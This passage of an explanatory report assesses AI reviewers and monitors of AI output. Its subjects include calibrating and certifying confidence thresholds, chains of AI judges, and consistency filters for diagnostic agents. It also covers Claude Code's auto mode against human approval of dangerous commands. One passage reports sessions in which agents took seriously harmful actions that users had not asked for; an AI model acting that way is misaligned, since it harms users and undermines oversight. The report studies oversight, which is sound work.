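Agreement is better for saving computation. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers settled used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. Ding also compared agreement with stated confidence and token probabilities on 50 questions, and none of the three was clearly best.

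### Disagreement between reviewers

A second model can sometimes spot a mistake that the first repeats every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that when a model answered consistently, other models disagreed with it more if the answer was wrong.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turned this into a check that needs little compute. A second model reads the first model's answer without generating any text, and the check uses the probability that the second model assigns to each token. Low probabilities mean the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was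 smaller or absent on some trivia questions, and both studies used small models. Neither method can detect an error that the two models share.

A hospital can estimate *p* more directly from votes if it counts how often each pattern of votes turned out to be wrong. For Kohli's nine judges, *p* is 9.1% after a unanimous vote and 37% after a split one. The 9.1% could not have been inferred from the unanimous vote alone.

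### Recalibrating a score

Any of these scores can be converted into a better probability if the hospital has past orders that pharmacists have marked as harmful or safe. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)),

where *s* is the raw score and the labelled cases determine *a* and *b*. Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps that can only go up, so it can follow any rising pattern but needs more data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found Platt scaling the safest default for panels of AI judges. A panel's votes produce only a few distinct scores, and isotonic regression memorised the cases it was fitted to.

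*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had three AI judges score diagnoses, and they scored more strictly than doctors did. To correct for this, the researchers used 330 expert evaluations to fit a separate isotonic curve for each judge and each type of score. Afterwards the judges agreed with one another much more closely, and their average score matched the doctors' average.

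The method guaranteed the match in averages, though, so the match is weak evidence of accuracy in individual cases. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) removed nearly all the average bias from AI ratings of answers to work tasks, yet the recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. A constant would have removed the bias just as well. It also warns against calibrating to the wrong quantity. A score that predicts the average rating doesn't give the probability that a rating reaches 7. Likewise, the hospital should calibrate to whether an order was harmful rather than to how highly pharmacists rated it.

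The share of harmful orders in the test set matters too. Harmful orders are rare, so the hospital might build a test set in which half the orders are harmful. A score that corresponds to a 50% chance of harm in that set corresponds to only about 2% on the ward, where safe orders outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. To correct for this, the hospital can multiply the odds from the test set by 1/49.

### Certifying a threshold

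Recalibration gives a best estimate, but the hospital may want firmer evidence before it lets the referee approve orders alone. Two measures describe a rule for automatic decisions. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the hospital approves unflagged orders and escalates the rest, coverage is 93.5% and selective risk is 0.43%.

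The idea of abstaining when confidence is low goes back at least to a rule that Chow published in 1970. *Learn then Test* (2021) provides a general way to certify the threshold. The hospital chooses a limit on the selective risk, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance of being wrong about it, such as 5%. It then takes labelled orders that the rule would have approved, and asks how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit. For *n* orders, *k* errors and a limit of *α*, that probability is

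P(Binomial(*n*, *α*) ≤ *k*).

If it is 5% or less, the threshold passes.

With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − *α*)ⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, the hospital needs 59 approved orders without an error to support a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For a rate below 1% it needs 299, and for its own limit of 0.5% it needs 598. With one error, it needs 93, 473 and about 950, respectively.

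The test works even with a poor score, but the system can then decide fewer cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this kind of control works whatever the quality of the underlying model.

It can also reject a rule that meets the limit. The hospital's true risk of 0.43% is below the 0.5% limit, but 598 approved orders would contain two or three harmful ones on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 8%. The hospital would need more than 50,000 labelled orders to have an 80% chance of certifying a risk so close to the limit.

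### Trying many thresholds

A hospital will usually test several thresholds and choose the one that approves the most orders. Each bad threshold has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the hospital tests 20, the chance that at least one bad threshold passes can be much higher. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% by the number of thresholds tested. With 20 thresholds, each is allowed at most a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, and the number of error-free orders needed to support a 5% limit on the error rate rises from 59 to 117.

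In fixed-sequence testing, the hospital starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones in a sequence it chose beforehand, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%, because the hospital can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes. However, a single error among the few orders with the highest scores can end the testing immediately.

Many systems skip these precautions and use whichever threshold looked best on the labelled cases, as He and colleagues did with Minority Sentinel. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this practice on models that return a probability for each option they are given. The threshold that looked best fell short of the target accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test met the target in all of them.

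### When the cases change

The binomial test's guarantee holds only if past and future orders are random draws from the same population. Suppose the hospital opens a ward for frail patients where 6% of proposed doses are harmful instead of 2%. Even if the reviewer's miss and false-alarm rates stay the same, the share of unflagged orders that are harmful triples to 1.3% in that ward.

Brom and Weigang found that such failures are common. They set a threshold for 95% accuracy on requests in English, then applied it to the same kinds of request in 51 other languages and regional versions. The 95% guarantee held in only eight. Ordinary typing errors also caused guarantees certified on clean text to fail. A hospital should therefore repeat the certification when it changes the model, the prompt, the record system or the mix of patients, and keep labelling a random sample of approved orders to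 detect unplanned changes.

### Passing cases to stronger judges

A referee can escalate to a stronger model before involving a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) describes a chain of AI judges that compare two answers and predict which one people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, like the fast filter in Claude Code's auto mode. If its confidence is below a certified threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and if the last model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict.

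Jung and colleagues first needed a usable confidence score. GPT-4's stated confidence and its token probabilities both overestimated how often people would agree with it, by an average of about 22 points on one test. The researchers instead prompted the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results, which roughly halved the error.

They then used 500 labelled comparisons and fixed-sequence testing to certify the thresholds. With a target of 85% agreement with people on chatbot answers, the results over 1,000 random splits of the data were:

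| Method | Cases decided | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Trust GPT-4 when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 with the threshold that looked best | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Certified chain of three judges | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The researchers designed the chain to succeed at least 90% of the time. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the decisions, and the two cheaper models made the rest. The chain also met its targets on answers from models that weren't represented in the labelled set, so a change in the cases removes the guarantee but doesn't always cause a failure.

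People disagreed more on the cases the chain declined, which suggests that it was declining the right ones. However, its target was agreement with people's preferences, and people can prefer an answer that is medically wrong.

A chain of judges helps only if the next judge is better on the cases that reach it. In Ding's data, sending uncertain questions to the largest GPT-4.1 model gave at most 36% accuracy, while using the medium-sized model for everything gave 40%. Like auto mode's second look, a chain also can't correct the first judge's confident mistakes, because those cases are never escalated.

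### *Unanimously Wrong*

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for a way to catch these confident mistakes. They studied an existing system that samples eight answers to a medical question from one small model, Qwen3-8B. The system stops if all eight answers agree. Otherwise, it searches medical texts and the model answers again, for up to eight rounds.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59%), and they were wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). On a much harder set written for experts, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. When all eight answers agree, the vote count can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

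Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the explanations behind the vote agreed, since an answer based on knowledge should come with the same reason each time. They took the concluding claims from the eight explanations and had another model estimate whether each pair of claims supported each other. This agreement was a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.587.

In the other test, the model wrote search queries for evidence against its own consensus answer, and the system retrieved up to eight documents. The model then answered eight more times with the documents in view, under an instruction to change its answer only if the evidence justified it. The new majority vote overturned 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. The instruction alone overturned none, and unrelated documents overturned only 1.0% of the wrong answers, so the effect came from the evidence itself.

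One question described a patient who developed pneumonia after a week in hospital with a stroke, but all eight answers named a bacterium typical of infections caught outside hospital. After the search found material on hospital infections, all eight new answers named the correct bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

The test is much less decisive across the whole set. It overturned about 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones, so only about one in three overturned answers had been wrong. Among the answers it did not overturn, the error rate was still 12.2%. A graded score that combined the number of answers that stayed the same with the agreement among the explanations was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.685.

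The researchers then used the binomial test to certify a threshold for this score. They calibrated on half of the questions, trying 20 thresholds for each of two groups of questions, with a Bonferroni correction for all 40. With the error limit set at 15%, the rule answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions in the other half, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The guarantee applies to the 15% limit, not to the observed 9.0%.

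The error rate of the unanimous answers was already below 15% before any filtering. The method lowered it from 13.4% to 9.0% but withheld nearly half of the answers. If the same rates held for all 746 questions, the system would answer about 413 and get 37 wrong. It would withhold the other 333 answers, of which about 63 would be wrong. That would stop almost two thirds of the errors, but a clinician who took over the withheld questions would find that the system had been right on four out of five.

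With more labelled questions, the rule could answer 89% of the unanimous cases under the same 15% limit. The researchers could also certify a 10% limit, but only for 22% of the cases. The guarantee covers the average across all specialties, and some had higher error rates. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the answers the rule approved were wrong, though this figure comes from only 42 unanimous questions.

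### Is a 9% error rate acceptable in medicine?

A 9% error rate is almost certainly too high for decisions that nobody else checks. Given the hospital's costs, the referee may approve an order only if the risk of harm is below 0.5%. Not every wrong answer causes harm, but a 9% error rate would meet that limit only if fewer than one wrong answer in 18 did. Errors about which bacterium to treat probably cause harm more often than that.

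The figure comes from a small model on exam questions, and a stronger model with the patient's record should do better on routine orders. The rate could also be acceptable if a clinician still reads every answer and uses the score only to pick out the riskier ones to read first.

For automatic approval, the hospital should set the error limit based on its costs before asking how many cases it can certify. Wang and colleagues had about 373 unanimous questions for calibration. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would answer all of them correctly 15% of the time, so even a perfect score would not have been enough to certify any automatic answers at a 0.5% limit.

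## Do AI reviewers make medical and other high-stakes work safer?

To show that a reviewer makes medicine safer, researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without it and count how many came to harm. Few studies come close to this. Many use exam questions, which have known answers and involve no real patients. Simulated consultations are harder because the system must decide what to ask and which tests to order. Cases rebuilt from hospital records add the gaps and ambiguities of real patients, and in live use clinicians may also ignore the reviewer. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that most of the research was still at the stage of benchmarks and controlled tests.

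### Exam questions and planted errors

Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz (2025), in *Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate*, gave two debaters different sources. Both were copies of GPT-4o, but one could look things up only on the Mayo Clinic's website and the other only on WebMD. They read a medical note, argued over whether it contained an error and answered each other's arguments. A referee that saw only the arguments then ruled. The test used 500 notes adapted from exam questions, in a balanced mix of sound notes and notes with a planted error:

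| Reviewer | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One agent, no website | 66.0% |
| One agent with WebMD | 70.2% |
| One agent with the Mayo Clinic's site | 72.6% |
| AutoGen, a system of four agents | 74.6% |
| Debate between the two sources | 78.8% |

Two doctors who had earlier checked notes from the same collection were right 81% and 69% of the time.

The result supports giving reviewers different sources, but it doesn't show that the debate itself helped. Maiga and colleagues report no test of a single agent with both websites, and such an agent might have done as well for less money. A debate run cost about $30, compared with $5 for a single agent. The lead over AutoGen could also be due to chance.

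If the debate missed errors and raised false alarms at the same rate, both rates would be about 21%. At the hospital's base rate of 2%, the debate would then catch 16 of the 20 harmful orders in every 1,000 and falsely flag about 208 safe ones, so only one flag in 14 would be correct. The system was also less accurate on notes about pregnancy (71.4%), apparently because it misread vital signs that are normal in pregnant patients. A hospital would need to test such groups separately.

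An AI reviewer can prevent some unsafe drug recommendations by looking up the drug's regulatory status. For *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 questions in which the most plausible answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given a severe warning. Five open models working alone recommended such a drug 90% to 99% of the time. When each model also acted as an auditor, which searched the web for the drug's status and could send the answer back up to three times, the rate fell to between 36% and 41%.

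The search may not account for all of that drop. The models working alone were told to end by naming the correct option, while the audited ones could reply that no option was safe. Every question was also a trap, so a system that refused to recommend anything would have scored perfectly, and the test can't measure false alarms. Even with these advantages, the auditor let through more than a third of the drugs. Between 14% and 26% of the calls to the agents produced no usable output, which may explain some of the misses. The hospital could block withdrawn drugs more reliably with an ordinary program that checks each order against an up-to-date list.

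### Simulated patients

General-purpose agent systems, which plan, search the web, run code and check their progress, have shown small gains at a high price. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, compared Llama 4 alone with OpenManus, an open-source agent system built on it. Two of the tests simulated consultations and two used written questions. The table gives the most accurate version of OpenManus on each:

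| Test | Llama 4 alone | OpenManus | Tokens used, compared with Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations based on exam cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 12 times |
| Consultations based on hospital records | 21.0% | 28.0% | 12 times |
| Hard medical questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 106 times |
| Expert biology and medicine questions | 5.0% | 8.6% | 14 times |

Only the gain on the hard medical questions was statistically significant. On that test, GPT-4.1 scored 28.8% in a single pass, using about as few tokens as Llama 4, so choosing a better model raised the score nearly as much as adding the agent system. Manus, a commercial system with a built-in verifier, scored 16.1%. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the reviewer's effect, and the models are now old. But they show that extra steps can use a lot of computation without making answers much more accurate.

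*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which builds a panel into the agent that makes the diagnosis. One model plays five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost of tests. On 304 difficult published cases, the panel running on OpenAI's o3 was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 79% for o3 alone, but spent about 70% less on tests. A version set up for maximum accuracy reached 85.5%. Doctors averaged 20%, though they had to work without colleagues or reference sources.

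At the cheaper setting, the panel mainly reduced unnecessary testing and hardly changed how often the diagnosis was right. All five doctors are the same model, so the challenger probably shares many of the others' blind spots.

Google's guardrailed AMIE has a reviewer with a much narrower job. AMIE interviews patients by text and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan, but only a doctor may give the patient medical advice. A guardrail agent checks AMIE's replies against that rule before the patient sees them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested the system on 60 acted scenarios (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025). Its interviews and draft plans got better ratings than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors who worked under the same rule.

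The clinicians weren't used to working that way, and the researchers acknowledge that the test probably underestimates them. The test also compares AMIE as a whole with people, so it can't show how much harm the guardrail agent prevented. But the design has a clear advantage in that the agent only has to judge whether a message gives individual advice. That is much easier than judging whether the advice is right, which is left to a doctor.

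### A critic and a filter on the same cases

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) tested two safeguards on one diagnostic agent: a critic that could prompt the agent to change its diagnosis, and a filter that kept the diagnosis but passed doubtful cases to a clinician. The critic didn't help, but the filter caught most of the errors.

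The test used the records of 551 patients from one American hospital, each of whom had one of seven conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. A language model played the patient, using the history in the record. The agent could ask questions and request examination findings, blood tests and scan reports, and had ten turns to settle on a diagnosis. It ran on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. It was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the best local model and 90.7% for GPT-5.2.

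The critic was MedGemma, a smaller model trained for medicine. Before committing to a diagnosis, the agent could send the critic its list of possible conditions. The critic replied with weaknesses in the list and dangerous alternatives. Accuracy with the critic available was 87.1%, about seven fewer correct diagnoses among the 551 cases than without it. A difference that small may be due to chance, but there was no sign of an overall benefit, though pneumonia was a partial exception.

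The filter used the agreement between repeated runs. The agent worked through each case five times from the beginning, and could ask different questions each time. A small language model converted each of the five diagnoses into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "appendicitis" and "acute appendicitis" come out close together. The consistency score is the average similarity over all ten pairs of runs,

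*S* = [2 / *N*(*N* − 1)] × Σ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ),

where *N* is the number of runs, *e*ᵢ is the list of numbers for run *i*, and the sum covers each pair once. A score of 1 means that all the runs gave the same diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues then simulated a rule that let the agent decide alone when the score was at least 0.90:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 269 | 3 | 272 |
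| Case goes to a clinician | 230 | 49 | 279 |
| Total | 499 | 52 | 551 |

The agent kept 49.4% of the cases and was right on 98.9% of those. The totals give an accuracy of 90.6%. This is slightly higher than the earlier 88.4% because this analysis scores each case once across its five runs.

### Why did the filter work when the critic did not?

The critic's task was harder because it could also lead the agent to change correct diagnoses to wrong ones, and correct diagnoses outnumbered wrong ones by nearly eight to one. If the critic had led the agent to fix 20% of its errors, the gain would have been cancelled if the agent had also changed 2.7% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

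The filter can work without identifying the right diagnosis, and its false alarms take up only a clinician's time. Of the 279 cases it referred to a clinician, 230 were false alarms because the agent's answer was right. A critic that led the agent to change that many right answers would have introduced 230 errors.

For the same reason, the 98.9% isn't comparable with the critic's 87.1%. The filter selects the easier half of the cases and doesn't improve any diagnosis by itself. Any gain in safety depends on clinicians correcting the errors passed to them. If they corrected all 49, three wrong diagnoses would remain among the 551 patients, and if they corrected only half, about 28 would remain.

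The experiment also doesn't show that consistency detects errors better than a critic, because the two signals led to different actions. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a system in which the critic's objection sent the case to a clinician. Such a system would make the comparison fairer and would be sensible for the hospital to try.

Consistency did beat the agent's token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.860 compared with 0.747. A second experiment suggests why. The researchers withheld the history from the model playing the patient, so it had to make up its answers. The agent's accuracy fell to 70.2%, and its diagnoses varied much more between runs. The token probabilities fell only slightly on average, and for pneumonia they rose even as accuracy dropped. A model can state a diagnosis fluently and with high confidence when the evidence is poor, but a fresh interview will then often produce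 a different diagnosis.

### Where consistency fails

Checking for consistency misses errors that an agent repeats on every run. The researchers also tested an agent built on Qwen-3.5 on 990 published case reports from ten specialties. The AUROC for consistency fell to 0.719. At the best threshold they tried, the agent kept 32.0% of the cases and was still wrong on about 10% of those. In one case of high blood calcium, it settled on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the cause was an overactive parathyroid gland. It had matched the case to a familiar pattern and overlooked the evidence that would have distinguished the two conditions.

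Some of the errors came from faults in the answer key. One patient's record listed diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, although the scan report described a different condition that had no billing code of its own. The agent's answer matched the scan report but was scored as wrong. Doctors reviewed 181 of the hospital cases and judged that in 4.4% of them the agent's diagnosis was valid even though it disagreed with the record.

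Three errors in 272 cases is also a small count. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.2%, so the result can't show that the agent meets a limit of 0.5%, the one that the medication hospital's costs imply. More runs made the filter stricter:

| Runs per case | Cases the agent kept | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 3 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 1 |

Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one. The threshold also depends on the model that measures similarity. At 0.85, one such model kept 73.9% of cases and another kept 62.6%, and the extra cases brought no gain in accuracy. A hospital that copied the 0.90 threshold without the rest of the set-up would therefore get a different filter. It should certify its own threshold, as *Unanimously Wrong* did for medical questions.

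The agent was less accurate on older patients, and an early analysis suggested that this might also be true in the cases it decided alone. The hospital should therefore check the error rate for each age group before letting an agent decide alone.

The consultations were simulated using real patients' records and didn't affect anyone's treatment. The study can't show how clinicians would handle the cases passed to them, or whether they would stop checking closely after agreeing with the agent four times out of five.

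### What happens in live clinics?

One study of live care found fewer errors, but its AI checked clinicians' work rather than another AI's output. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where a tool called AI Consult reads clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. In a sample of visits rated by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms.

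Those ratings are better evidence than benchmark scores because the reviewer worked with busy clinicians and incomplete notes. But they measure the quality of decisions, not patients' health, and the study found no statistically significant difference in whether patients later reported feeling better. OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, took part in the research.

The result may not carry over to an AI reviewer that checks another AI. A clinician who has examined the patient has information the tool lacks, and can use it to dismiss a bad warning. An AI agent under review usually has only the record, which the reviewer may have read too. Two language models also often make the same mistakes, while a clinician and a language model probably make different kinds. But clinicians can also ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one.

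In the Utah prescription pilot, human reviewers check an AI's decisions in live use. The figures published so far measure how often doctors agree with the system, but not how many patients it harmed or protected.

### Code review at OpenAI

Software companies have far more everyday experience with AI reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that checks every code change proposed inside OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It comments on finished code, unlike Codex's Auto-review, which approves or rejects an agent's actions.

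When the reviewer comments on a change inside OpenAI, the programmer edits the code 52.7% of the time. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and 46% of those comments lead to an edit, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. An edit doesn't prove that there was a bug, and some programmers may ignore a correct comment. But programmers probably wouldn't edit their code this often if most of the comments were useless.

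Trębacz and colleagues give no overall miss rate. They say that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes, but they publish no numbers for this. They measured how many known problems the reviewer could find again. When the reviewer had less computation, its performance dropped faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code, so shared errors could be the cause, though OpenAI suggests only that such code may be harder to check.

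The reviewer could find more bugs if it commented more often, but OpenAI chose to have it miss some in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. For a comment with probability *p* of being right, the aim is to maximise

*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking the comment) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a missed fault could do. Suppose checking a comment loses 5 points and a false alarm loses another 20. If fixing the fault gains only 10 points, the comment is worth making when it is at least 83% likely to be right. If the fault is a harmful drug order and catching it gains 1,000 points, a 2.5% chance is enough. The hospital should therefore tolerate many more false alarms than OpenAI does, as long as pharmacists keep reading them.

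Giving the reviewer access to all of a project's code, and letting it run that code, made it more accurate and less noisy. Earlier reviewers mostly saw only the lines that had changed. This improvement fits the evidence from medicine that reviewers do better when they can look things up.

Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of a news article, reports that OpenAI has since started putting every engineer's changes through an AI security review that can block them without a person's involvement. It also reports that OpenAI's review models reached "superhuman" results on benchmarks, but it gives no error rates from daily use. Those rates matter more now that the AI can block changes, because a programmer can ignore a mistaken comment but has to get a mistaken block lifted.

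### Accounts and contracts

In finance, the measured evidence comes mainly from a company testing its own product. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis system from Isotopes AI. Some agents plan the work and write code, while critics check the code, charts and final output. Any critic can veto the work and send it back.

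The researchers examined 522 customer sessions. In 130, the first attempt passed every critic. In the other 392, a critic sent it back for changes, after which the user accepted the result in 351 sessions and rejected it in 41. The paper reports a success rate of 92.1%, but this counts every session in which the user didn't reject the result, even if the user overlooked a wrong total. The researchers also couldn't tell how often a critic had sent back work that was already right, so the 351 sessions may include many false alarms.

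The code critic accounted for 337 of the 351 recoveries. The critic of the final output caught seven of the 48 remaining faulty sessions. Many of the remaining problems were misunderstandings of what the user wanted, which the output alone may not reveal. In one example, the code critic noticed that the system had failed to read invoice numbers, dates and amounts from PDF files. A program could find empty fields like these without a model. Retries after a veto used 38.6% of the computing credits that customers paid for in those 392 sessions.

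The researchers also asked both their system and a single agent to find a $40 discrepancy between nine invoices and an expense report. The single agent was right in six of ten attempts and expressed high confidence in all ten. The system with critics was right in 18 of 20. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance, and repeated attempts at one task are weak evidence about others. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones, much as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did when they reviewed their own answers in 2023.

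AI reviewers for legal work seem to be only proposals so far. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues list legal documents among the areas where an uncaught error could be serious, but they didn't test their system on any. A law firm could start with a narrow reviewer that checks whether each case cited in a draft exists and contains the quoted words. A lawyer would still have to judge whether the case supports the argument.

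## When must a person make the final check?

In experiments, people often approved dangerous actions and accepted wrong advice. Yet organisations often give a person the final decision on an AI's output because they assume people catch what automatic reviewers miss.

### How well do people catch dangerous actions?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks with an AI agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. They blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode, Claude Code's automatic referee, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

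Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or auto mode had been able to block a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Some dangerous commands may look harmless to both people and models. If so, a person who checks what a referee has approved will add less than the person's overall catch rate suggests.

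Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is often called approval fatigue, meaning that people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them closely. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even when they had barely started.

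The study may underestimate how well people check work in their own jobs. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A pharmacist who could harm a patient has more reason to look carefully. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in this test. Still, these limits can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, at least for routine requests.

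Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

### Where should the system ask a person?

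Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People seem to pay more attention when judging a whole plan, but these figures don't show that they catch more errors, since most single actions are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan because they want something else. Asking too often can lead people to stop checking. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

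The hospital could therefore ask a doctor to approve a seven-day course of treatment once, instead of approving each dose. The approved plan would include the drug, the dose, the duration and when to repeat the blood tests, and an automatic reviewer could compare every later order with it. If a new kidney result arrives on the third day, the doctor should review the plan again, because they approved it without that result.

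### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect someone who is well rested and has only a few cases to read.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested 44 doctors in Pakistan for automation bias. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

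Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one of these errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is usually fatal, and supported this with results from an electrical muscle test that the doctors had never received.

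Doctors given sound AI suggestions averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, while those given suggestions with errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the average loss on them was about 28 points. Yet only about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

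This trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. A 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues did compare clinicians with their own unaided performance. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy to 61.7%, 11.3 points below their baseline, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the model also showed which parts of the chest X-ray it had used, accuracy was 63.9%, a small improvement that could be due to chance.

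Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

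Seeing patients' outcomes may not be enough to correct doctors' bias toward following an AI. Khusainov (2026) describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, in which 223 doctors treated imaginary patients and learned whether each one recovered. The doctors often followed an AI's wrong classification even when the outcomes contradicted it.

No real patient was at risk in these experiments, and some contained far more errors than a good system would make. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. But that analysis looked for systematic differences between notes written with and without the chatbot, so it can't show whether the doctors would have noticed a mistake. A lower error rate could also make people less watchful. The hospital's pharmacist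 would see 49 safe orders for every harmful one, which would build much more trust than seeing ten correct mammograms.

### What makes human review work?

A reviewer needs few enough cases to stay alert. The hospital's hypothetical AI reviewer flags 65 of every 1,000 orders, and a pharmacist might have to read all 65 in one shift. Anthropic's testers were catching almost nothing by their 50th request. Reading a drug order is different from approving a command, so the limit for pharmacists could be higher or lower, and the hospital should measure it.

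The person checking also needs time. In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) argue that clinicians can't meaningfully oversee an AI if their organisation gives them neither the information nor the time to inspect its output. But time isn't sufficient, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice.

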